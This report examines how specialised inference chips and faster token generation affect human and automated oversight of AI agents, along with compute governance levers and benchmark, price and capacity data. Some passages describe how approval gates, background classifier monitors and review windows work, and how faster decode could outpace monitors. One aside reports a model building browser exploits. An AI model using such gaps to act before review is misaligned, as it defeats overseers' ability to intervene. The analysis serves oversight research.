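# How specialised inference chips affect the oversight of AI agents and the governance of computing power

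## What inference is, and how AI agents and computing power are overseen

Inference-specialised chips are processors designed mainly to run artificial intelligence (AI) models rather than train them. They can make a model's output faster, cheaper or both. This affects two largely separate kinds of oversight. One is the supervision of AI agents by people and, increasingly, by other programs. Agents are models that work in a loop, choosing actions such as running code or sending messages and then reading the results. The other is compute governance, in which governments use control over chips, data centres and cloud services to regulate AI. Both rely partly on assumptions about the speed, cost and location of AI computation, and a new kind of chip can make any of these assumptions wrong.

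### Training, inference and two meanings of "fast"

Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. A single training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but the computation for many answers adds up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from around 2020 in which inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning, and Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90% of its workload.

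Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*, Andrew Ng calculates that a person reading 250 words a minute reads around six tokens a second. Output much faster than this is still useful for agents, because they can easily produce hundreds of thousands of tokens of plans, drafts and commands before showing anything to a user, and slow output is a bottleneck for that work.

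Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole input at once and produces the first token of its output. In decode, it writes the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. According to *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), a study of the graphics processors that do most AI work, arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. It limits decode because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every step and does relatively little arithmetic with them.

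*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) puts this into a formula. Take a request with *x* tokens of input and *y* tokens of output, on a system that serves *B* requests together as a batch. The time it takes is roughly

*L* = (*ax*² + *bx* + *c*) + *y*(*d* + *eB* + *fBx*)

where the letters *a* to *f* are constants that depend on the model and the hardware. The first bracket is prefill, which grows with the square of the input length. The second is the time per output token in decode. Its main part, *d*, is the time it takes to load the weights, and the whole batch shares that cost. The other two terms grow as more requests join.

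Latency is how long one user or agent waits for output, and throughput is how much output the system produces for all users together. Improving one can worsen the other. Suppose, for illustration, that loading the weights takes 10 milliseconds and each request in the batch adds 0.1. A user alone on the system gets a token every 10.1 milliseconds, or about 99 a second. With 100 users in the batch, each gets a token every 20 milliseconds, or 50 a second, but the system produces 5,000 a second in all. The larger batch roughly halves each user's speed and cuts the cost of a token to about a fiftieth. An operator could instead use smaller batches and charge more for faster output, without new hardware. The better choice depends on the use. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) gives chatbots as a case where latency matters most, and background form processing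 as one where throughput does.

### An agent fixes a bug

*Agent loop*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent asked to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. In the first round of the loop, the agent runs the project's tests and finds that three fail. In the second, it opens the faulty file and the test file. In the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. It then writes a one-line report, and the loop ends.

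In every pass, the agent reads its input, reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. A tool is any program the agent may use, such as a file editor, a command line or a web search. The model only produces text, so the software around it recognises a tool request in that text, carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one message. The input gets longer with each pass because it includes the whole history, although the server can reuse much of its earlier prefill work. For the chip, a pass consists of prefill, decode and a wait while the tool runs. Faster inference shortens prefill and decode but not the wait, such as the minute a test suite might take to run.

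Someone who wants to control this agent can step in before it acts, while it is running, or after it has finished.

Before an action, an agent can be overseen through an approval gate, a point where it must wait for permission. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes a manual mode in which the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. The programmer would see the proposed change to auth.ts and could refuse it, in which case the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries something else. The gate can also be run by an automated monitor, a model or other program that checks an agent's inputs, reasoning or actions and can flag or block them. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* described manual approval of each action as Claude Code's default, but in current versions an interactive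 session starts in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

The programmer can interrupt the agent during a run. In Claude Code, one key cancels the tool call in progress, and a typed correction reaches the model as soon as the current calls finish. Interrupting helps only if somebody is watching and understands what is happening before the next action. A cap on the number of passes or on spending is a cruder control, but it works with nobody watching. The last response can push spending slightly over the cap, because the software compares costs with the limit after each response arrives.

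After an agent has acted, the user can review its logs. Claude Code records each message, tool call and result in a file on the user's computer. It also copies a file before editing it, so that the user can restore the old version. These copies cannot undo other actions, such as changing a remote database or releasing new code to a live website.

The review window is the time in which someone can still stop or undo an agent's action, starting when a reviewer could first see it. For the edit to auth.ts, it opens when the request to edit appears. If there is an approval gate, the action waits until the programmer answers, which might take seconds or days regardless of the chip's speed. If there is no gate, the edit goes through at once, but the window stays open for as long as restoring the saved copy would still fix the problem. If the agent went a step beyond Anthropic's example and released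 the repaired login code to a live server, the window for that action would run from the request until the release took effect. Without a gate, that might be too short for anyone to read the request. The release would also largely close the window on the earlier edit, since restoring the file would not help a customer who had already logged in through a faulty version.

Speed matters most when an action is hard to reverse and nothing makes the agent wait. Irreversible actions seem to be a small minority. In early 2026 Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, typically an email to a customer. That figure probably understates the risk, because the analysis took each call in isolation and could not detect how a series of harmless-looking steps adds up. Anthropic's view is that good oversight means being in a position to intervene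 when it matters, rather than approving every action. The review window is a measure of whether anyone is in that position, and for how long.

### Why governments took hold of chips

Compute governance starts by comparing the technical inputs to an AI model, which Sastry and colleagues list as data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy once they are public, and states have a poor record of containing them. Sastry and colleagues cite the failed American attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so while one firm is using a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. Officials can also count chips and compare their specifications. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip at the time, would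 draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

Very few firms make AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks the industry, reports that a single company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, so the chips also have few owners. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

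Training suited this kind of control particularly well because it took thousands of chips working together for weeks, only a few organisations could afford it, and more computation reliably produced a more capable model. A regulator who monitored the big clusters might learn of a powerful model before it was finished. Running a model is much harder to monitor, since a single copy may need only a few dozen chips, and copies can leak or be stolen. Sastry and colleagues concluded that rules on deployment would never be enough without rules on development, though they thought that tracking chips could still show who held the most capacity for inference. They also acknowledged that training computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that better algorithms and hardware would force regulators to keep revising any limit they set.

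Governments have four main levers:

- Export controls restrict who abroad may buy advanced chips; the United States has applied them broadly to AI chips for China since October 2022, and in January 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), moved chips of the Nvidia H200 class to case-by-case review.
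- Training-compute thresholds place legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train.
- Reporting duties make companies tell the government about large training runs or large clusters, as an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, did.
- Checks on cloud customers, which borrow the "know your customer" idea from banking, require a company that rents out chips to find out who is renting them.

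The last of these levers affects even the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies. None of the levers is fully effective. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power.

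*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that compute governance as practised governs training, while capability is moving to deployment. This is partly because of inference scaling, which means getting better results from a model by using more computation when it runs. Some of the tools for overseeing training are hard to apply to inference. A cloud company can easily identify a customer who books a large cluster for a long training job. To oversee inference, it would have to interpret a stream of small requests, many of them sent by programs.

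### Three questions

Inference-specialised chips could disturb these arrangements in three ways:

1. Do they shorten the time people have to review what agents do?
2. Do they raise the number of agents that somebody has to watch?
3. Do they move the points where governments can act from training to deployment?

These three questions need separate answers. The review window depends on latency, while the number of agents depends largely on what it costs to run them, and the batch example shows that an operator can lower either latency or cost by raising the other. A chip that generates tokens ten times as fast, but at a much higher price, could shorten the window for a few valuable agents and leave the total number about the same. If a chip instead halved the price of a token at the old speed, more agents would be put to work without any of them running faster. Whether control shifts towards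 deployment depends on how much capability developers can gain from computation after training, and on what the law counts.

Automated monitors also run on inference, so they can gain from specialised chips as well as the agents. If tokens get cheaper, a company can afford to check every action instead of a sample. If latency falls, the monitor may reach its verdict in time to block an action rather than only report it. But monitors and agents may not gain equally. A monitor that reads a long record and returns a one-word verdict does most of its work in prefill, while an agent that writes long stretches of code does much of its work in decode. A chip built for decode would then speed up the agent more than the monitor, and a chip built for prefill would do the reverse.

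## Benchmarks of specialised inference chips

How much a decode chip can speed up an agent depends on how severely memory limits an ordinary chip's speed. A short calculation gives a good estimate of the speedup and explains how two accurate benchmarks of the same machine can differ by a factor of sixty.

### The memory limit on decode

For each new token, a chip has to fetch the model's active weights, which are the weights used in the calculation. In a dense model, all weights are active. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, so its active weights may be a tenth of the total or less.

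Take a dense model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each. That makes 70 gigabytes (GB). SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a reference page from a research firm that tracks the chip industry, lists a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes (TB) a second for two leading graphics processors (GPUs), Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355X. One reading of the weights therefore takes

70 GB ÷ 8,000 GB/s = 0.00875 s = 8.75 ms

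and a single user gets at most 1 ÷ 0.00875, or about 114 tokens a second. The older H100, with 3.35 TB a second, manages about 48 by the same sum.

Arithmetic takes up very little of the time needed to generate a token here. Each weight takes part in roughly two operations per token, so a token needs about 140 billion operations. A B200 can perform 9,000 trillion operations a second at four-bit precision. At half that rate, to allow for one-byte weights, the arithmetic for a token takes about 0.03 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. For a single user, doubling the number of arithmetic units would therefore barely change the speed, while doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double it.

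Ordinary GPUs can exceed 114 tokens a second. An operator can split the model across eight of them, so that each reads an eighth of the weights. That raises the limit to about 914 tokens a second, before accounting for the time the chips need to exchange results. Storing each weight in half a byte doubles the speed again but may reduce accuracy. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so a single reading of the weights can yield three or four tokens. These limits leave out the time the chip spends reading the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation. For an agent with a long history, this can add substantially to the reading time.

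### One machine, two speeds

Batching raises total output. If 50 people share the example chip, a pass still takes little more than 8.75 milliseconds but yields 50 tokens, or about 5,700 a second in total. In theory, about 280 users could share a pass before the calculations took as long as reading the weights. In practice, long contexts keep batches well below that size, because users share the weights but each has a separate KV cache, which takes up memory and reading time.

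Serving more requests at once can greatly increase a system's total output but slow the response to each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's current flagship system. With five requests at a time, each user got 160.9 tokens a second and the system produced 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, each user got 31.9 and the system produced 48,929. Total output rose 61-fold, while the speed for each user fell to a fifth. The wait for the first token also grew, from 0.2 seconds to 9.2 for the slowest tenth of requests, and an agent may face that wait on every pass through its loop.

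The cloud company CoreWeave published a more extreme case in July 2026. Its system produced 441,740 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, while serving 16,384 queries at once. Each query received about 27 tokens a second, which is roughly four or five times as fast as a person reads but much slower than the same model would run for a handful of users. Total throughput helps to estimate how many agents a data centre can support, but has almost no bearing on how long anyone has to review one of them.

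### What each design gives up

Groq and Cerebras, two American companies that started out as rivals of Nvidia, address the memory limit most directly. Their chips keep the weights on the processor itself, in static memory (SRAM), rather than in separate memory chips beside it, as ordinary AI chips do. SRAM is far faster but takes up much more silicon for each byte. Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's technology and now sells the design as Groq 3 LPX, according to *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026).

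Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026), a Portuguese report on the first benchmarks, puts the bandwidth of one Groq 3 chip at about 150 TB a second, nearly 19 times that of the B200. But the chip holds only 500 MB, against 288 GB for one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. A 70 GB model would fit on one Rubin GPU but would need 140 Groq chips. A full LPX rack has 256 chips, which hold 128 GB in total. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need eight racks for its weights alone.

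Spreading a model this thinly creates another delay, since the chips must constantly exchange small results. Peddie (2026), in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, gives the time for a transfer as

*A* + *N*/*B*

where *A* is a fixed delay before the first bit arrives, *N* is the amount of data and *B* is the bandwidth of the link. When *N* is small, a faster link barely helps, and *A* makes up most of the wait. Groq therefore works to shrink *A*. Its compiler, the software that prepares a model for the hardware, fixes in advance the clock cycle on which each chip will calculate, send and receive, so the chips need not negotiate each transfer. The price is flexibility. Conventional chips devote much of their silicon to caches and scheduling that cope with unpredictable work, and Groq gives some of this up.

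Even so, communication rather than memory seems to limit the machine's speed. At the record speed of about 3,400 tokens a second, each token takes 0.29 milliseconds. If all 256 chips could read at once, they would read the tested model's weights, about 31 GB at one byte per weight, in less than a thousandth of a millisecond. More memory bandwidth would therefore probably not make the machine much faster.

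Cerebras avoids many of the links between chips by making a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, which other manufacturers cut into dozens. Each wafer holds 44 GB, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a post on the Cerebras blog. A model too big for one wafer runs through several in sequence, each holding some of the layers. The trillion-weight model would need 23 wafers, or four of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which SemiAnalysis lists at 278 GB each. Both SRAM designs therefore use a lot of silicon per model to gain speed, which suits a popular model whose customers will pay for quick answers but not a rarely used one.

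A second approach gives each stage of inference its own hardware. Nvidia proposes using Vera Rubin GPUs for prefill and LPX racks for decode. *Cerebras Launches Disaggregated Inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a service that uses AMD GPUs for prefill and Cerebras systems for decode. The operator has to move the KV cache from one machine to the other and estimate in advance how much prefill and decode customers will need. If the estimate is wrong, some of the hardware sits idle. Operators can also buy the two capacities separately, so a company could expand prefill for its monitors without making its agents any faster.

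Google's eighth generation of Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), announced in April 2026, has separate chips for training (the TPU 8t) and inference (the TPU 8i). The TPU 8i gives up less flexibility than the SRAM designs do, because it keeps general arithmetic units and large, rewritable memory. It could still train a model, though less efficiently than the TPU 8t.

The Sohu chip from Etched, an American start-up, runs only transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The company says this restriction leaves more silicon for arithmetic. In June 2024 Etched announced the chip and promised that a server with eight of them, running a 70-billion-weight Llama model, would reach more than 500,000 tokens a second in total across all users. Extra arithmetic helps with prefill and large batches, but by the calculation above it would do little for a single agent. If developers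 moved to a different type of network, the chips would lose most of their value.

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, goes furthest by building the model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip does not have to fetch them from memory. Its first chip, introduced in February 2026, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The company measured its speed at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Customers can make small adjustments to the model's behaviour but cannot replace the model. Taalas says it needs about two months to build a chip for a new model. Developers release models so often that some of these chips would be out of date soon after delivery.

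These designs also differ in whether they can train models. Training continually rewrites the weights and stores several other values for each one, commonly taking about 16 bytes per weight in all. Nvidia markets Vera Rubin for agents, but it is also a full training machine. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026), Koparkar reports that it trained models up to twice as fast per GPU as the earlier GB300 system, and that 1,024 of its GPUs finished a benchmark run on DeepSeek-V3 in about four minutes. Cerebras used its wafers to train its own family of language models in 2023. At 16 bytes per weight, an LPX rack has room to train a model of about 8 billion weights at most, and Nvidia sells it only for decode. A Taalas chip cannot train the model built into its circuits.

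A chip that cannot train a model may still do much of the computation that training requires. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its first training run, the model attempts many tasks and a program scores the attempts. Generating the attempts is inference, so a developer could do it on fast decode hardware and use GPUs only to update the model. This complicates any proposal to treat inference chips as harmless to sell.

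### Products and plans at the end of 2026

Vera Rubin is on the market, and Nvidia entered it in the November 2026 benchmarks as an available system. Groq 3 LPX is a little behind in reaching the market. Nvidia announced its full production on 24 August 2026 and named Nebius, a cloud company, as the system's first customer, but in September Peddie still described the deployment at Nebius as a plan.

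Customers have used Cerebras's CS-3 for some time, and OpenAI opened a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware on 13 August. The split service with AMD GPUs was running in mid-November. The next system, the CS-4, has three wafers in a rack. Cerebras introduced it on 18 August and expected to begin deliveries in the third quarter, according to 快科技's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. Talpade's figures for the split service are from three months later but still come from the CS-3. Talpade also mentions an undated CS-5 and a plan to spread the split design across hundreds of megawatts of data centres by the end of 2027. A CS-4 rack draws about 130 kilowatts, so one hundred megawatts could power about 770 racks, not counting the power needed for cooling and any GPUs used for prefill.

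### Records and chosen comparisons

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, on Groq 3 LPX. This test is the best-known measurement of a specialised chip. The table compares it with other results, including figures from Er and from NVIDIA (2026) for much larger models. All speeds are for one user.

| Model | System | Context or load | Tokens a second | Measured by |
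|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | 100,000-token context | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, in Peddie |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cerebras | 100,000-token context | 882 | Artificial Analysis, in Pixel Magazine |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | – | over 4,400 | Cerebras, in 快科技 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | – | up to 750 | Cerebras, in Er |
| Kimi K3 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1,024 requests at once | 50.4 | NVIDIA |
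| Kimi K3 | GB300 NVL72 | 48 requests at once | 56.2 | NVIDIA |
| DeepSeek-R1 | CoreWeave cluster | 16,384 requests at once | about 27 | CoreWeave |

The Groq result is strong evidence about the hardware because an outside firm measured it, tested a rival system under the same conditions, and used a context long enough to resemble an agent's. The longer context did not slow the rack, which reached 3,382 with 10,000 tokens of context and slightly more with 100,000. Cerebras promises that each wafer in the CS-4 will be up to twice as fast as the last generation. If the tested system was a CS-3, doubling its speed would still leave Cerebras at about half of Groq's speed on this model.

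Gemma 4 31B is a small model, and nobody has published a comparable speed for LPX on a frontier-size model. Pixel Magazine made the same objection and noted that the cost was also unknown. The CS-4's higher figure comes from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. Only about 5 billion of its weights are active, so the system reads roughly a sixth as many weights per token as it would for Gemma. Because the two records were set on such different models, they don't show which machine is faster.

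The highest speed for a frontier model is 750 tokens a second, which Er reports for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about fourteen times the speed of OpenAI's standard service, which ran the same model at about 53 tokens a second, according to 机器之心's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6 Sol被OpenAI加速了14倍* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news site. Er also puts the speed at 11 times that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode, which implies about 68 and 150 tokens a second. These models are no longer the newest, but the gaps are still informative. In mid-2026, a customer with access to the right hardware could run a leading model at five to fourteen times the usual speed. The record speeds of several thousand tokens a second belonged to much weaker models, which are less likely to be put in charge of anything important.

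Vendors have considerable freedom in choosing what to compare. Cerebras advertises the CS-4 as up to 30 times faster than GPUs. Dividing 4,400 tokens a second by 30 gives a GPU speed of about 147. Yet the active weights of GPT-OSS-120B take up less than 3 GB in OpenAI's four-bit release, and a B200 could read them well over 2,000 times a second. Delays between steps would keep a real GPU far below that rate, but a speed as low as 147 tokens a second suggests that each GPU is shared among many users. Part of the thirtyfold gap would then come from batching rather than from Cerebras's wafer.

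Talpade's post has a subtler example, in which a wafer has 350 times the SRAM and 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300. The bandwidth ratio is correct only if it uses the 8 TB a second of the GPU's external memory. The post therefore uses the GPU's small on-chip memory to compare capacity, but its large external memory to compare bandwidth. If both comparisons used the external memory, the wafer would still lead in bandwidth but have about a sixth of the GPU's capacity.

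Nvidia's main claim for Vera Rubin comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons (2026) presented it in March as a replacement for tests on a six-month cycle, which had become too slow to keep up with new models. Version 1.0, released in November, replays agents' coding and office tasks, checks the tool calls against reference answers, and reports results at many levels of load. Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index, which scores chips as multiples of a GB300's performance, is another attempt to replace single headline numbers.

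Nvidia measured how much its systems could produce with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, while giving each user at least 50 tokens a second. In provisional results, 32 Vera Rubin GPUs handled 1,024 requests at once on 101 kilowatts, while 48 of the older GB300 GPUs handled 48 requests on 60 kilowatts. Vera Rubin produced about 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt, but each agent ran slightly slower. At this setting, Vera Rubin lets an operator run about 13 times as many agents on the same power and does not shorten the review window for each one.

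Nvidia chose both the speed floor and the model. Across three models, the gain per kilowatt ranged from five to ten times. In the headline comparison, the GB300 system ran at 56.2 tokens a second, somewhat above the floor, so it could probably have served a few more users. An operator could also use the improvement to serve each user faster. With the same number of users on both systems, Vera Rubin gave each user three to five times the speed.

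### From tokens to finished tasks

*AgentX*, a second benchmark for agents, shows that they spend only part of their time generating text. SemiAnalysis built it from 393 real Claude Code sessions whose users had agreed to take part. The firm recorded the length and timing of each request, replaced the text with synthetic tokens of the same length, and now replays the sessions on different hardware for an hour at each level of load. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* reports that the median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output.

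Writing 444 tokens takes an agent 8.4 seconds at 53 tokens a second, 0.6 seconds at 750, and 0.13 seconds at Groq's record speed. Going from 53 to 750 tokens a second saves nearly eight seconds on each pass. Going from 750 to Groq's record saves less than half a second, which a slow tool or a busy network could easily cancel out. The agent also still needs time to process its input, a step called prefill. In *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), more than 95% of the input was already in the KV cache from earlier passes, but the remainder could still be up to 7,000 tokens per request, about 16 times as many as the agent writes.

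AgentX uses synthetic text, so it cannot measure whether a faster system gives worse answers. At its launch in August 2026, the benchmark covered GPUs from Nvidia and AMD but no specialised decode chips, with Google's TPUs due later in the year. SemiAnalysis also removes the calls that Claude Code makes to its own security monitor, so an operator who used AgentX to plan capacity would leave out part of the computing needed to check the agents.

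Cerebras's own tests show how much speed gets lost between tokens and tasks. On GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times as fast on Cerebras hardware as on OpenAI's standard service, though it wrote about 14 times as fast. If *p* is the share of the original time that went on writing, and everything else took as long as before, then

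1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/14) = 5.6

which gives *p* of about 0.88. A job that used to take 100 minutes would have had 88 minutes of writing and 12 of other work. The fast service cuts the writing to about 6 minutes, for a total of 18. By then, about two thirds of the time goes on things a decode chip does not touch, and even an infinitely fast one could not finish the job in less than about 12 minutes. The estimate is rough, since 750 is a maximum and the average was probably lower. If so, writing took up even more of the original time, and faster chips have more left to gain.

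Cerebras ran another test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. GPT-5.6 Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes on the fast service, and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. This is a weaker test of the hardware because the two models may write answers of very different lengths and they ran inside different software.

A 5.6-fold speedup is still a large change for someone trying to follow an agent's work. Er quotes Jeffrey Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, who used to wait a couple of minutes for a task and now finds it finished before he can switch to another. Wang counts this as a gain in productivity, and it may well be for a user who reads the result. But a user who hoped to interrupt the agent halfway now has perhaps twenty seconds instead of a couple of minutes.

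### How much comes from the chip

OpenAI's next fast service makes specialised hardware look less important, because it offers a large part of the same speed-up on general-purpose GPUs. In October 2026, the company released an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, and writes up to eight times as fast as the standard mode. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, credits improvements to the inference software, and quotes an OpenAI engineer who says that Astra itself can write fast low-level code for the chips. In August, specialised wafers had sped up a different model by a factor of 14. The comparison is loose, because neither company has published the batch sizes behind its standard and fast modes, and some of either gain may come from putting fewer users on each machine.

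Talpade's results come closer to isolating one cause, the split of prefill and decode between different chips. On 14 November, Cerebras moved prefill for its GPT-OSS-120B service from its own systems to AMD GPUs and kept the same CS-3 systems for decode. Output per megawatt rose fivefold at the same speed per user.

For Vera Rubin, the effects of the chip and the software are harder to separate. The reasons Nvidia gives for its results include faster memory and faster links between GPUs, along with better reuse of the KV cache, smarter routing of requests and new code for particular models. In training, which offers a rough check, Vera Rubin was up to twice as fast per GPU as a GB300 system that Nvidia describes as highly optimised. Training relies more on arithmetic and less on memory bandwidth than inference does, so the chip's own contribution to inference could well exceed a factor of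 two, but it is unlikely to account for the whole elevenfold gain. Software for older chips also keeps improving. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes to widely used inference programs that developers made with AgentX as their benchmark.

A different model can also speed up inference without a new chip. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* lists Mercury 2 as the fastest model, at 939 tokens a second. Mercury 2, made by Inception Labs, uses diffusion, which refines many tokens in parallel instead of writing them one at a time, so each reading of the weights yields more tokens.

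Providers compress weights and cap the length of answers to save time and money, which can lower quality. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) measures the loss. Of 103 services offering open-weight models in November 2026, 24 scored significantly worse than the same models on Artificial Analysis' own machines. A monitor running on one of those 24 services would return its verdicts sooner or more cheaply, but might miss things that the original model would have caught.

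## Statistics on prices, chip capacity and the number of agents

A chip that produces more tokens per kilowatt does not necessarily increase the number of agents at work. The operator could keep the saving as profit, cut prices, or run a larger model at the old price. Whether the number of agents rises depends on what customers pay for a finished piece of work, how many chips exist, and how much work people want agents to do. The statistics on prices and chips are fairly good, but those on agents are poor.

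### The price of a fixed level of performance

Token prices from different years are hard to compare, because newer models usually give better answers for the same number of tokens. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from Epoch AI, therefore holds quality fixed. It tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score at each point since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. On average this price fell by 47% a quarter. After four quarters, 0.53⁴ or about 8% of the original price remains, a 13-fold fall in a year.

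*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye's (2026) summary of the report, gives an example of a steep fall in price. OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. Roodman and Bye put the fall at 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year, far above their own average. Part of the reason is that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

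The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in *The Price of Progress*, while CatalystNeuro's August 2026 post, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, estimates a fall of about 30-fold over the previous year. Compounded over two years, a 5-fold annual fall reduces a price to 1/25 of its starting level, while a 30-fold annual fall reduces it to 1/900.

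Two objections apply to all of these figures. Benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for paid work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge, and a cheap model that matches o3 on exam questions might not match it over a long task. Prices can also differ from costs. Nils Lehr, an early commenter on the summary, points out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. If investors withdrew it, prices could rise even while the technology improved.

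Raw chip performance explains only a modest part of the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance per dollar of new AI chips rose by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025. If chips contributed a factor of 1.49 to a 13-fold fall, other causes contributed a factor of nearly nine. Gundlach and colleagues point to better algorithms and economic forces as well as hardware. Specialised decode chips can't have contributed much before 2026. Epoch AI's sales data show that Nvidia's chips made up more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's made up much of the rest.

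That could change with the newest systems. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin lowers the cost of a token 35-fold compared with the GB300 in Nvidia's own test, which replayed coding agents' sessions. Nvidia's results on other tests were much smaller, and cloud companies don't have to pass the saving on. But if even half of the saving reached customers, prices would fall by more than they do in an average year.

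### The cost of a finished task

The cost of a task is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens the task uses. Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, in which agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If a company replaces a chat request with an agent over a year in which the price of a token falls 13-fold, it pays 15/13 of the old amount, or about 15% more.

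Fortune (2026), using data from the corporate spending platform Ramp, reports that the effective price American businesses pay for a million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. The median request in SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark has 142,000 tokens of input and would cost about 10 cents at the September price. A job that took 100 such requests would cost just under $10, or less if the provider gave a larger than average discount on cached input.

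Some tasks cost far more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used published security fixes to build attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The same amount would cover 2.5 million GPQA questions answered with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Buyers can also spend the saving on a stronger model. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. In Ramp's data, about 53% of usage in early August went to frontier models, the most capable ones, although much cheaper models could by then match the frontier models of a year or two earlier. The share had dropped to 45% by September, so some businesses were switching to cheaper models.

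Ramp's effective price, which tracks the average token that companies buy, fell by 41% in about two quarters. At Roodman's average rate, the lowest price of reaching a fixed level of performance would have fallen by 72% in that time. The two figures measure different things, but one would expect a gap in this direction if companies were using part of the gain to get better answers rather than lower bills.

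### Capacity to run agents

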